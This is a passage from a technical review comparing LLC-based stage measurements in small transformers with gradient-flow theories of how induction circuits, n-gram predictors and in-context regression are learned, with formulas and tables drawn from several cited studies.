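Wang and Murfet's last experiment comes closest to testing whether degeneracy influences what a network learns. They trained small transformers to decide whether a string of parentheses is correctly formed. The training data left out strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order, such as "))((". A model can therefore succeed in training either by checking the nesting or by counting. Testing the model on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned, because a model that checks nesting rejects them and one that counts accepts them.

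Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so the free energy formula favours the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find strings that should raise one rule's LLC more than the other's. They added such strings to the data and trained 100 models on each version.

| Training data | Measured effect on the LLC | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
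| With strings meant to raise the LLC of nesting | Rises for nesting, hardly changes for counting | 0.004 |
| With strings meant to raise the LLC of counting | Falls for both, much more for nesting | 0.497 |

An accuracy near 0 means that nearly all the models count. In the second row, all 100 models counted. In the third, the LLC of counting fell, although the detailed prediction was that it would rise. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the data was too large for a method that assumes tiny changes. But the LLC of nesting fell further, and more models learned to check nesting, as the theory predicts from the relative values of the two LLCs.

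In both cases, the models moved towards the rule whose LLC had improved relative to the other. Hoogland and colleagues had no such evidence for the language model. However, this evidence does not prove that the LLC caused the shift, because the added strings also changed the gradients at every step of training and could have made one rule easier to learn for reasons unrelated to degeneracy. Separating the two explanations would require strings that change the LLC of a finished solution but have little effect on the early gradients.

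## Stages derived from gradient flow in simplified attention models

Deep linear networks already showed that gradient descent can produce stages of learning without a Bayesian posterior. To derive such stages for attention models, mathematicians use gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small training steps, in which the weights w follow a differential equation:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\nabla L(w)$$

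Time t corresponds to the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. L is usually the population loss, which removes batch noise as well. Nobody can solve this equation for a full language model, so researchers simplify the data, the model or the training procedure until they can. Some replace the flow with two or three large gradient steps. The order of learning in a theorem may therefore follow from the equations or from how the researchers set up the proof.

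### How a product of weights learns in steps

Take a model with two weights, a and b, whose output is their product. It should output a target s, and its loss is ½(s − ab)². Writing a prime for the rate of change over time, gradient flow gives

$$a' = b\,(s - ab), \qquad b' = a\,(s - ab)$$

The speed of each weight is proportional to the other weight, so when both are close to zero, both barely move. At a = b = 0 the gradient is exactly zero, although the loss would fall if the two weights grew together. This is a saddle point, and training that passes near it has a loss plateau, a period when the loss hardly changes. (At a flat point of the LLC curve, by contrast, the loss can be falling quickly.)

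If the two weights are equal, the product u = ab follows

$$u' = 2u\,(s - u)$$

At first u grows exponentially at a rate of 2s, and later it levels off at s. Starting from $u_0$, it reaches half its target at

$$t = \frac{1}{2s}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{u_0} - 1\right)$$

With $u_0 = 0.0001$, this is about 4.6 for s = 1 and 15.6 for s = 0.25. For most of that time, u stays close to zero. For s = 1, u is only 0.01 at t = 2.3, and the loss has fallen by 2%. The later rise from 10% to 90% of the target takes 2.2 units of time.

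Suppose a model contains both products and its loss is the sum of their losses. The total starts at 0.53, drops to about 0.03 once the model has learned the stronger pattern, and stays there until the model learns the weaker one. The loss therefore falls in steps, even though the gradient flow equation is smooth. On the later plateau, the weights are near another saddle point, where one product has reached its target and the other is still zero.

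Longer chains of weights take more time to learn. For three equal factors, the equation becomes $u' = 3u^{4/3}(s - u)$, so initial growth from u = 0.0001 is about 14 times slower than with two factors. With s = 1, the product reaches half its target at about t = 20.7, compared with 4.6 for two factors. Other things being equal, gradient flow learns stronger patterns and shorter chains first.

When other things are not equal, the size of the initial weights can determine which of two patterns comes first. From u = 0.0001, the weak pattern with two factors comes first, at 15.6 against 20.7 for the strong pattern with three. From u = 0.01, the strong pattern comes first, at 3.8 against 6.4.

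Unequal weights can remove the plateau. If a starts at 1 and b at 0, then b grows at speed s from the beginning, while a cannot change until b has. Attention models often start in a similar state. An untrained head spreads its attention evenly, so later weights already receive a usable input, though they may be close to zero themselves.

In a transformer, predicting a memorised bigram uses only the embedding and the unembedding, while predicting by induction also uses the weights of two attention heads. The product model therefore suggests that transformers learn bigrams first. This is only an analogy, because the softmax makes attention more complicated than a product. Linear attention, which has no softmax, is closer to the product model, and researchers have analysed its training on regression tasks.

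### From unigrams to bigrams within one context

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman et al. (2024) trained transformers on Markov chains, sequences where each token depends only on the one before it. For every sequence, they drew a new random table of transition probabilities, usually over two or three tokens. Memorising these tables wouldn't help, so the model has to estimate each sequence's probabilities from the context.

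One strategy is to form an in-context unigram estimate by counting how often each token has appeared in the current sequence. The better strategy is to count in-context bigrams. The best estimate adds one to the count of every possible successor before dividing by the total, so successors that have not yet appeared still get some probability. For example, if there are three tokens and A has been followed by B three times and by C once, the estimates are 4/7 for B, 2/7 for C and 1/7 for A.

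In simulations, a two-layer attention-only transformer first predicted all tokens with equal probability, then used in-context unigrams, and then switched to in-context bigrams. Its loss dropped to the level of the unigram strategy, fell only slightly for a long time, and dropped again as the induction circuit formed. The loss of one-layer transformers never dropped a second time. When each token depended on the two before it, a transformer with three heads per layer went through four phases, ending with in-context trigrams.

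The unigram solution seems to delay the bigram solution rather than help the model reach it. Edelman and colleagues also trained transformers on chains where unigram counts carry no information. These models learned faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain.

To explain the phases, they analysed a much smaller model without a softmax. It has a table W that compares tokens, in place of the second layer, and a list of weights $v_j$ for looking back j − 1 positions, in place of the first. The score that position p gives to an earlier position q is

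$$\sum_j v_j\, W(x_p,\, x_{q-j+1})$$

and the model adds up the scores of all positions that hold the same token. If only $v_2$ is nonzero and W is the identity matrix, a position scores 1 when the token before it matches the current token, which gives bigram counts. If only $v_1$ is nonzero and every entry of W is 1, all positions score 1, which gives unigram counts.

The analysis starts from equal weights and two possible tokens, and calculates the first gradient steps accurately enough to show the order in which the weights are learned. The first step makes W favour matching tokens, with diagonal entries growing about four times as fast as the others. It gives the positional weights no useful information and mostly raises $v_1$. $v_2$ becomes the largest positional weight only in the second step. The comparison in the second layer therefore has to be partly right before the first layer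 can learn which position to attend to. If W is still nearly uniform while $v_1$ is the largest, the model computes unigrams, which is how the analysis explains the unigram phase.

They also proved that two gradient steps can reach the full bigram solution. To do this, they chose the learning rates and weight decay, replaced cross-entropy with a margin loss, and switched to harder chains for the second step. Their result therefore depends on a curriculum that ordinary training does not have.

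Another weakness is that the small model spends little or no time on the unigram solution when trained in simulation, so it hardly shows the plateau it is supposed to explain. But the calculation led to the surprising prediction that the positional weights for looking back one, three and five tokens would all grow, although only looking back one token is useful. The full transformer did develop this alternating pattern, shortly before its second drop in loss.

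### Why training slows at a shorter n-gram

The calculation by Edelman and colleagues covers only the start of training. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, examined the loss around the intermediate solutions. In their data, every sequence follows its own random rule, in which each token depends on the previous n − 1 tokens.

Their model is a two-layer attention-only transformer in which first-layer heads attend by position alone. The heads' outputs sit side by side instead of being added together, and the second layer's attention weights translate directly into predicted probabilities. In this model they constructed weights that count in-context n-grams:

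1. Head h in the first layer copies the token h places back, so each position holds a record of the n − 1 tokens before it.
2. The second layer compares each record with the last n − 1 tokens of the context, and multiplies the number of matches by a constant c.
3. When c is large, the softmax puts nearly all attention on the positions where every token matches.
4. The prediction is the average of the tokens at those positions.

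Given the sequence A B C D B A A B, a trigram model predicts the next token from what followed "A B" earlier, which is only C. A bigram model uses what followed "B" earlier, which is C and A, and gives each a probability of one half. The trigram model becomes the bigram model if the head that attends two places back is switched off by setting to zero both the weights that copy its token and the weights that compare it.

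The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to any weight θ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_y \big(p_\theta(y) - p(y)\big)\,\frac{\partial \ln p_\theta(y)}{\partial \theta}\right]$$

where $p_\theta$ is the model's prediction and p is the true distribution given the whole context. At the bigram solution, the error in the first bracket is often large. Suppose that after B the next token is C with probability 0.9 if A came before B, and 0.1 if D did, and that the two cases are equally common. The bigram model predicts 0.5 in both cases, so its errors are −0.4 and +0.4.

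To correct the two errors, training would have to change the two predictions in opposite directions, which no small change to a single weight can do. In the switched-off head, the copying weights have no effect while the comparing weights are zero, and vice versa. The output of the remaining weights depends only on B, so changing them shifts both predictions equally, and the two errors cancel. The two sets of zero weights are in the same position as a and b at the saddle point of the product model.

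The theorem makes this precise with a bound on the size of the gradient:

$$\lVert \nabla L \rVert \le \sqrt{c}\;O\!\left(\mathbb{E}\lVert p_k - \hat p_k\rVert^2\right) + O\!\left(T\sqrt{c}\,e^{-c}\right)$$

Here T is the context length, $p_k$ the true distribution given the last k − 1 tokens, and $\hat p_k$ its estimate from counts. Varre and colleagues say that the estimation error decays exponentially with T. The mean squared error of an observed frequency normally falls only as 1/T, but even this slower decay makes the bound go to zero when c grows in proportion to T. With finite contexts and weights, the gradient is small but not zero, so they call these solutions near-stationary.

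The theorem explains why training would slow down at a shorter n-gram, but it doesn't establish whether training gets there, how long it stays, or what it learns next. Varre and colleagues suggest that curvature or batch noise eventually moves the weights away. They also extend the result, under further assumptions, to solutions that match any subset of the earlier tokens, such as only the token three places back. In their data the most recent token is no more informative than the others, so training could pass through different sequences of subsets, and the theorem gives no reason for it to add tokens in order of distance.

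The order of the stages comes from a simulation in which the simplified model was trained on trigrams with five tokens and contexts of length 32. Both first-layer heads began with uniform attention. On a later plateau both attended to the previous token, and finally one moved to the token two places back. In a run with 4-grams, the plateaus of the test loss matched the losses of the shorter n-gram estimators. The simulation used neither weight decay nor a changing learning rate, so the training schedule did not impose these steps.

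### Memorised bigrams before the induction circuit

When every sequence has a new rule, a model has no bigrams to memorise. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) uses data on which both memorising bigrams and counting in context improve predictions. Most characters follow the bigram frequencies of a small Shakespeare text with 65 different characters. Within each sequence, however, a few trigger characters always have the same successors, which are chosen anew for each sequence. The letter "a" might always precede "b" in one sequence and "q" in the next.

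Two-layer transformers predicted these successors with at least 95% accuracy after the first occurrence, compared with about 55% for one layer. To see how the ability develops, Bietti and colleagues froze most of a two-layer model at random values and trained four matrices, each with a separate job:

| Trained matrix | What it should store |
|---|---|
| Feed-forward matrix | Memorised bigrams |
| Second-layer output matrix | Which prediction belongs to the character a head attends to |
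| Second-layer key matrix | Which earlier position matches the current character |
| First-layer key matrix | Attention to the previous position |

The researchers treat each matrix as a lookup table. If $u$ and $v$ are unit vectors, the matrix $v u^\top$ returns $v$ when multiplied by $u$, and almost zero when multiplied by a vector nearly at right angles to $u$. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so a sum of such matrices can store many pairs $(u, v)$. The researchers can then check what fraction of the intended pairs each matrix has stored.

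When they trained all four matrices together, the model memorised the bigrams quickly and learned the induction circuit more slowly. Their explanation is that the current character is a strong clue from the start, while attention spread over the whole context mostly adds noise. They observed this order in simulation but did not prove it.

They studied the order in which the parts of the induction circuit form separately, by removing the feed-forward matrix, training only on successors that the context determines, and freezing some matrices for the first 300 iterations. The output matrix could learn its pairs while attention was still uniform, but the key matrices learned nothing until the output matrix had started to learn. The second-layer key matrix was easier to train first than the other key matrix. The circuit thus formed from the top down, although training both key matrices together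 worked better than training either first.

The output matrix can learn under uniform attention because the correct successor is certain to appear somewhere in the context, while any other character appears only at its usual rate. Averaging over many sequences isolates the correct successor's small excess in frequency. The resulting output matrix still gives almost random predictions, but it provides a signal for the second-layer key matrix to learn which positions are useful to attend to. The key matrix in turn provides a signal for the first layer.

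Bietti and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem with one gradient step per matrix, in the order output, second-layer keys, first-layer keys. They assume a single trigger, uniform character frequencies, unlimited data and a loss computed only at the second occurrence of the trigger. For the last step, they also replace the softmax with a linear approximation. The theorem shows that learning the matrices in this top-down order works, but the procedure imposes the order, so the evidence that training tends to follow it comes from the freezing experiments.

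The model also learned the circuit more slowly when the training data had fewer triggers, rare triggers, or triggers that changed from sequence to sequence. Each of these conditions gives some part of the circuit fewer or less consistent examples, which is comparable to lowering s in the product model.

### Proofs that start with the first layer

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, prove convergence with the opposite order. In their task, each position has at most one parent, an earlier position whose token determines the probabilities for the token at the current position. The parents are the same in every sequence, but the transition table changes from sequence to sequence. If each position's parent is the one just before it, the task is an in-context Markov chain and the solution is an induction circuit.

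They first trained a two-layer attention-only model with all its weights free and found that only three blocks of weights grew: a first-layer matrix that links positions, a second-layer matrix that compares tokens, and a part of the output matrix that turns the attended tokens into a prediction. For the proof, they kept only these three blocks and fixed the output block. They trained the first-layer matrix alone, then froze it and trained the second-layer matrix. With long enough sequences, the first layer learns to attend to the parents and the loss comes close to its minimum.

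The main insight is that the first-layer gradient for each pair of positions approximately measures their χ² mutual information, which is zero if the two tokens are independent and grows with their dependence. A token can't depend more strongly on a distant ancestor than on its parent, so attention to the parent grows fastest.

Nichani and colleagues' formula also helps explain the alternating pattern that Edelman and colleagues found. For a chain with two possible tokens, let λ be the sum of the two probabilities of staying on the same token, minus one. The gradient for looking back m tokens is proportional to the average of $\lambda^{m+1}$ over all chains. If the probabilities are uniformly random, this average is 1/6 for one token back, 0 for two and 1/15 for three. Looking back two tokens gives no signal because chains that tend to repeat tokens cancel out those that tend to alternate.

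In the proof by Nichani and colleagues, the first layer can learn first only because the second layer's comparison matrix starts at a small multiple $\beta_0$ of the identity, so it already slightly favours matching tokens. The first-layer gradient is proportional to $\beta_0$ and would be zero if $\beta_0$ were zero. The mechanism is the same in the analysis of Edelman and colleagues, but there the model has to learn to favour matching tokens, so the second layer learns first.

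Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Induction Heads*, extend the theory to tokens with several parents. (This is not the Chen who led the study of polygons in a toy network.) Their model has a feed-forward block between its two attention layers. The heads of the first layer copy recent tokens, and the feed-forward block decides which of them to compare. It does so through the similarity

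$$\sum_S c_S^2 \prod_{h \in S} \langle v^{(h)}, v'^{(h)} \rangle$$

where S runs over small sets of heads, $v^{(h)}$ and $v'^{(h)}$ are what head h has copied at two positions, and $c_S$ is a trainable weight. If each head copies a single token, the product for a set is 1 when all its tokens match and 0 otherwise. Raising one $c_S$ above the rest therefore selects which earlier tokens matter.

Chen and colleagues prove that training converges in three phases. The feed-forward block selects the informative tokens, then each first-layer head concentrates on one of them, and finally the second-layer attention sharpens. According to Varre and colleagues, the proof relies on a three-stage training procedure and an initialisation that points the heads at different tokens from the start, which eliminates the plateaus at shorter n-grams. The three phases are therefore steps in building one solution,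 and the model does not pass through simpler predictors on the way. Attention-only transformers also lack the feed-forward block that selects the tokens in the first phase.

Plateaus at shorter n-grams depend on heads learning to copy different tokens, but both proofs avoid the problem of how this happens. Heads that start out alike receive the same gradient, so something has to make them different first. Nichani and colleagues observed that trained multi-head models divide the parents between their heads, but left the dynamics of this division to future work.

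### Output weights before attention

Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, tested directly whether the order of training matters. In their main task, the model decides whether a string of any length contains a particular symbol s, which it must identify from labelled examples. The model has one attention head, with an attention weight and an output weight for each of d symbols. In the ideal solution, the head attends to s whenever it occurs. The output weight is 2 for s and 0 for every other symbol, so with a fixed bias of −1, the model outputs +1 for strings that contain s and −1 for the rest.

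They prove that some target symbols are impossible to learn by training only the attention weights or only the output weights. Starting from uniform attention, taking one gradient step on the attention and then training the output weights also fails. A three-phase schedule succeeds for every symbol: one step on the output weights, one step on the attention, and then further training of the output weights.

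This again happens because one set of weights scales the gradient of the other. When the output weights treat all symbols alike, moving attention from one symbol to another doesn't change the prediction, so attention has no gradient. But the output weights can already learn under uniform attention that s is more common in positive examples.

The analysis imposes the three-phase schedule, but simulations that trained both sets of weights together followed a similar course. With 50 symbols, attention began to shift noticeably at about step 31 and had nearly finished shifting by step 127, after the output weights had started to separate. Han and Ghoshdastidar also cite Yang and colleagues' (2024) gradient-flow analysis of a word co-occurrence task, in which the early phase of joint training mainly changes the output layer.

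Another of their experiments is closer to an induction circuit. They simplified the task of Bietti and colleagues by fixing the first layer so every position attends to the previous one, and trained only the second layer. The table gives average accuracies over 50 runs on both tasks.

| Training plan | Finding a symbol | In-context bigrams |
|---|---|---|
| Both together | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Attention only | 0.50 | 0.02 |
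| Output only | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| One attention step, then output | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| One output step, then one attention step | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Output step, attention step, then output | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the in-context bigrams, the two-step plan gave perfect accuracy but a training loss of 3.20 nats, not far below the 3.91 nats from guessing uniformly among 50 tokens. The model ranked the right token first but gave it little probability, and the last phase of training raised that probability.

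The order matters less with more heads. In a task that requires detecting two symbols at once, the researchers used four heads with random output weights. Training only the attention reached an accuracy of 0.94, about the same as the three-phase schedule (0.93), while joint training reached 0.99. They suggest that some heads happened to favour a target symbol from the start, so their attention had a useful gradient immediately. With many heads, attention may therefore not need the output weights to be trained first.

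Across these studies, simulations and proofs support different parts of the order:

| Study | Order seen when all trainable weights learn together | What the proof fixes in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues | Uniform, in-context unigrams, in-context bigrams | Harder data for the second step |
| Varre and colleagues | Shorter in-context n-grams before longer ones | Nothing about training; it concerns single points |
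| Bietti and colleagues | Memorised bigrams, then the induction circuit | One step per matrix, from the top down |
| Nichani and colleagues | Final structure reported, not the order | First layer, then second; second layer slightly aligned |
| Chen and colleagues | Three phases, in line with the theorem | Staged training and heads that start out different |
| Han and Ghoshdastidar | Output weights, then attention | Output, attention, output |

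None of the proofs derives all three stages in one model, from memorised bigrams to longer n-grams to an induction circuit. Such a proof would require data that contains all three kinds of pattern, and it would have to let all the weights train together.

### How long an induction circuit takes to form

The theorems with two or three gradient steps give no realistic duration, because a single step can be as large as the proof needs. The gradient formula of Nichani and colleagues does allow a rough estimate for the first layer, with the second layer held fixed. Let a be the attention that position i gives to its parent, and assume that only the parent carries information, with mutual information g. For S possible tokens and a context of length T, gradient flow then gives approximately

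$$a' = \frac{\beta_0\, g}{S\,T}\; a^2 (1-a)^2$$

Attention starts out uniform, at a = 1/i. Integrating from there to a = 1/2 gives a time of about

$$t \approx \frac{i\,S\,T}{\beta_0\, g}$$

when i is large. For a position in the middle of the context, i is T/2, so the time grows with the square of the context length. Doubling the context makes the wait about four times as long. A stronger dependence between tokens shortens it, as a larger s does in the product model, and a better-aligned second layer shortens it too.

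The wait is long because a appears squared. In the two-factor product, growth is proportional to u, so starting 100 times lower adds only 2.3 units of time when s = 1. Here, starting with attention spread over 100 times as many positions makes the wait about 100 times as long, before counting the factor T.

The formula also implies that later positions are learned more slowly than earlier ones. Bietti and colleagues saw this in the first-layer key matrix of their model, where the first 64 positions were learned much faster than the rest. They attribute it to triggers usually first appearing early in the sequence, and both causes could contribute.

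The scaling with the square of the context length T is specific to these assumptions. Nichani and colleagues give every position its own attention weights and compute the loss only at the end of the sequence. A model that shares its positional weights, or that learns from its predictions at every position, gets more signal per step, so its training time should depend less on T. AdamW also shortens plateaus by enlarging the updates to weights whose gradients stay small, so these times cannot be converted into step counts for a model trained with it.

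## How well the measured and the derived stages agree

No formula converts a derived training time into a number of AdamW steps, so a comparison with the two-layer language model has to rely mostly on the order of the stages and what the model learns in each.

| Stage | Steps | What the language model learns | Closest derived result | Same order? | Estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | Memorised bigrams | Memorised bigrams, before the induction circuit | Yes | Rises |
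| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | Memorised n-grams | None; the derived plateaus concern in-context n-grams | No counterpart | Rises |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads start to form | First-layer attention, which comes last in some analyses and first in others | Unclear | Falls |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form | In-context bigrams | Yes, after memorised bigrams | Rises |
| LM5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | Unknown | None | Unknown | Rises slightly |

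The measured and derived stages agree most clearly in their order, with memorised bigrams coming before induction. Bietti and colleagues found this order in simulation, and the product model also suggests it. Hoogland and colleagues note a more general version of the pattern, in which both of their transformers first learned the best prediction from the current token alone and only later learned to use the context. This agreement does not help much in choosing between theories, because the free energy formula also favours simple solutions first.

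LM2 is a poor match, because the language model memorises its n-grams, whereas the plateaus of Varre and colleagues concern in-context n-grams. Equating the two would also reverse the order, because longer n-grams come before the induction circuit in the language model, but in the derived sequence they come after in-context bigrams, which need that circuit.

The derived sequence also includes a phase that nobody has looked for in the language models. The transformers that Edelman and colleagues trained used in-context unigrams before in-context bigrams. A language model could similarly give a higher probability to any token that has already appeared in the text. One head that spreads its attention evenly would be enough, so this could happen in LM1 or LM2. Comparing each checkpoint's predictions with the token counts of the preceding text would show whether it does.

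### Does the circuit form from the top down?

Bietti and colleagues found that the second layer learns which tokens to match before the first layer learns to attend to the previous token. The language model appears to learn these in the opposite order, since its previous-token scores start to rise at about step 6,500 and its prefix-matching scores at about step 8,500.

Attention scores cannot show the order in which the weights are learned. Even a second layer with perfect weights would have a low prefix-matching score until the previous-token heads formed. Edelman and colleagues make the same point about their attention plots, where a change in the first layer can greatly alter the second layer's pattern.

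The K-composition scores are more useful because they depend on the weights, not on where the first-layer head attends. In a top-down sequence, these scores should rise before previous-token attention does, and they did. The future induction heads began to compose with first-layer heads near step 900, thousands of steps before the main rise in previous-token scores.

This evidence is only suggestive. A high composition score shows that the keys read the right part of the residual stream, but not that they match identical tokens. At first, the heads also composed with several first-layer heads, and some first-layer heads already attended more to the previous token during LM2. The two layers may therefore have developed together. Edelman and colleagues report that the evidence for the top-down order is clear in their minimal model but less clear in their transformer.

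The saved checkpoints would allow a better test. Researchers could take the checkpoint at step 6,500 and replace the attention of the two future previous-token heads with an exact previous-token pattern, as Scherlis did in trained models. If the second layer had already learned to match tokens, its prefix-matching scores would rise at once. If the scores stayed low, the second layer had not yet learned to do this.

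### What the derived times can predict

None of the derived times corresponds to step 900, 6,500 or 17,000, and a fit to these steps would mean little. In the product model with initial product 0.0001, a pattern of strength 1 reaches half its target at time 4.6. Step 17,000 comes 19 times later than step 900, so a second pattern would have to reach half its target at time 87, which requires a strength of about 0.033. Strengths could be chosen to match almost any other ratio too, because nobody has measured them independently.

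Changes in timing are easier to test. If repeated patterns count twice as much in the loss, their part of the gradient doubles, so under gradient flow a circuit that depended only on those patterns would form in half the time. Wang and Murfet found that induction heads formed earlier when repeated patterns had more weight, which matches the predicted direction. An exact halving is unlikely because AdamW rescales the gradients.

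Another test would be to change the context length. The estimate from the work of Nichani and colleagues suggests that previous-token attention takes longer to learn in longer contexts, although the size of the effect depends on their assumptions. Memorising bigrams doesn't require attention. Therefore, if the same language model is trained with contexts of 512 and 2,048 tokens, and the same number of tokens per step, the boundary at step 900 should move much less than the boundaries of the induction stages.

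### Two meanings of "plateau"

In gradient-flow theory, a stage is usually the long pause near a saddle point, and the drop in loss separates it from the next stage. In the LLC method, a stage is instead the period of change between two flat points, which mark its boundaries.

A derived plateau should therefore correspond to a measured boundary. For example, a plateau at the bigram solution should be compared with step 900, where the language model's predictions come closest to the bigram table, not with all of LM1.

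The language model's loss shows little sign of such pauses. Dividing the fall in loss in each stage by the stage's length in log time gives these average rates:

| Stage | Fall in test loss per unit of ln t (nats) |
|---|---|
| LM2 | 0.62 |
| LM3 | 0.67 |
| LM4 | 0.58 |
| LM5 | 0.32 |

The loss falls at almost the same average rate in each stage from LM2 to LM4, although what the model learns changes completely. A short pause at a boundary might not show in these averages, but a long one is unlikely.

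The theory can still be right about individual patterns even when the loss curve is smooth. In the product model, two patterns of very different strengths produce two clear steps in the loss. Thousands of patterns with a continuous range of strengths would produce thousands of small steps at different times, and their sum would look smooth. Natural text contains such a range, whereas a Markov-chain task has only a few strategies to learn. A smooth loss curve is therefore consistent with the theory but cannot confirm the plateaus it predicts.

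### The LLC along a derived path

Comparing the direction in which the LLC changes as well requires knowing how it should change along a derived path. Two-layer linear networks are simple enough for this to be calculated. Take a network with three inputs, three hidden units and three outputs. Its weights form two 3×3 matrices, A and B, and it outputs BAx for an input x. It has to reproduce a target matrix T of rank r, which means that T contains r independent patterns. The network learns these patterns one at a time under gradient flow from small initial weights.

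The solutions to BA = T form families. The network has 18 weights, so if the largest family has d dimensions, 18 − d directions change the output. Each of these directions contributes 1/2 to the LLC, as long as the LLC is not lower where families meet.

If T has rank 3, any invertible A works with B = TA⁻¹. This family has 9 dimensions, which leaves 9 directions and an LLC of 4.5. If T is zero, the largest family is the one where A sends every input into some plane and B vanishes on that plane. Choosing the plane takes 2 numbers, placing the three columns of A in it takes 6, and choosing B takes 3. The family therefore has 11 dimensions, which leaves 7 directions and an LLC of 3.5.

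| Rank of the target | Dimensions of the largest family | Directions that change the output | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 4.5 |

Aoyagi and Watanabe derived an exact formula for two-layer linear networks in 2005. For this network it becomes

$$\lambda = \frac{12(3+r) - (3+r)^2 + \delta}{8}$$

where δ is 1 if r is even and 0 if r is odd. It gives the same four values, so no lower value arises where the families meet.

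The LLC rises as the network learns the first two patterns but stays the same when it learns the third, so even in this simple case, a network can learn something new without a change in its LLC.

### Why a saddle point is not covered

These values belong to four different targets. A network training on a rank-3 target only passes near products of rank 0, 1 and 2, which are saddle points for that target. The definition of the LLC does not apply at these points because some nearby weights have a lower loss, so the volume of low-loss weights does not shrink to zero as the tolerance does.

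The estimator still returns a number. In the product model with loss ½(s − ab)², the saddle point at a = b = 0 has one direction with curvature s and another with curvature −s. Adding the contributions of the two directions, with the formula given earlier for a single direction, gives

$$\hat\lambda \approx -\frac{(n\beta s)^2}{\gamma^2 - (n\beta s)^2}$$

as long as nβs is smaller than γ. With the language model's settings, the estimate is −0.05 for s = 1 and −3.1 for s = 4. Above s = 4.6, the penalty can no longer hold the chain near the saddle point, and it escapes towards the solution. A strong penalty therefore makes the estimate stable at a saddle point, but the result is a small negative number that says nothing about how degenerate the solution learned so far is.

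One way around this is to compute the LLC for a different target. When a network has learned the two strongest patterns of a rank-3 target, its weights are at a saddle point for that target but at a minimum for a target that contains only those two patterns. The LLC for this reduced target is well defined and equals 4.5. On this reading, the sequence 3.5, 4, 4.5, 4.5 does describe the path. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that their estimator measures the LLC of some other function, for which the checkpoint is a critical point. The loss on the reduced target could be that function.

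This account does not allow for a falling LLC. In Aoyagi and Watanabe's formula, the LLC never falls as the rank of the target increases, for a network of any size. Gradient flow also cannot move from one minimum to a more degenerate one with the same loss, because it stops wherever the gradient is zero. Larsson's analysis allows such moves only because it adds noise. The LLC of a nonlinear network might fall while its loss also falls, as the LLC estimates do in LM3, but none of the derived paths includes such a stage.

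### The regression transformer

Theory and measurement agree most closely in the second model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, a regression transformer with two layers of four heads each. Unlike the language model, it includes MLPs. Each context contains up to eight pairs (x, y), where x has four random coordinates and y = t·x plus noise. Because t is new in every context, the model has to infer it from the earlier pairs.

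The LLC curve divides the model's training into five stages. The last column gives the LLC change divided by nβ = 66.7, which converts it into units of loss.

| Stage | Steps | Change in test loss | Change in estimated LLC | LLC change in units of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0 to 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | +0.32 |
| LR2 | 1,000 to 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | +2.23 |
| LR3 | 40,000 to 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | −0.18 |
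| LR4 | 126,000 to 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | −0.66 |
| LR5 | 320,000 to 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | +0.05 |

In LR1, the model learns to predict values close to zero for every input. This is the best prediction without context, because the rules average to zero. The mean squared prediction reaches its minimum of 0.1 slightly after the end of the stage. In a second experiment, Hoogland and colleagues trained similar models on finite sets of rules, whose average is not exactly zero. These models came closer to predicting with the average rule than to predicting zero, so the model in LR1 is unlikely to be simply shrinking its outputs.

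In LR2, the model learns to infer the rule from context. Hoogland and colleagues also saw smaller developments within this stage that no LLC boundary marks. The model first improved on early pairs while temporarily getting worse on later ones. The additional gain from the fifth to the eighth pair levelled off at about step 23,000, but predictions for the early pairs kept improving.

A simplified attention head without a softmax goes through the same two solutions. Suppose it has N earlier pairs and predicts

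$$\hat y = a\; x \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i$$

where a is a product of the head's weights. With four coordinates, a noise variance of 0.125 and N = 7, the expected loss is

$$L(a) = 4.125 - 8a + 6.93a^2$$

At a = 0 the head predicts zero and its loss is 4.125. The best value is a = 0.58, where the loss is 1.82. Because a is a product, a head with small initial weights starts near a saddle point at a = 0. Its loss stays close to 4.125 for a while and then drops.

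Zhang and colleagues analysed the full problem in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (2025). They found a single abrupt drop in loss when one matrix replaces the query and key matrices. When the query and key matrices are separate, training moves from one saddle point to the next, and the model uses one more principal component of the inputs each time.

The derived order of stages matches LR1 and LR2, but the details differ. Linear attention with small initial weights starts at the zero predictor, while the transformer needs about 1,000 steps to reach it. The second version of the theory allows several drops in loss within LR2, where the LLC method finds a single stage. It is unclear whether the transformer should have these drops, because its inputs vary equally in all four directions and each of its heads is wide enough to handle all four at once.

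### What the rising LLC adds to the loss

The last column of the regression transformer's table may explain why the boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000 are also visible in its loss. In LR1 and LR2, as in LM4, the LLC rises by almost exactly as much as the test loss falls. If the loss on the sampling batches fell by the same amount, the sampled weights had about the same average loss at step 40,000 as at the start of training.

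In LR1 and LR2, the LLC curve is nearly the loss curve turned upside down, so any plateau in the loss would automatically produce a flat LLC. Theory and measurement do agree, but for these two stages the LLC adds hardly any evidence beyond the loss curve.

Across LR3 and LR4, the test loss falls by only 0.12, but the average loss of the sampled weights falls by about 0.96. The transformer therefore becomes much less sensitive to noise in its weights. This fits the collapse in its layer normalisation, which makes many later weights irrelevant. The simplified head has no layer normalisation, so this collapse has no counterpart in the theory. During the same period, the transformer becomes worse at learning from contexts with unusually large inputs, which suggests that it is adapting to typical contexts.

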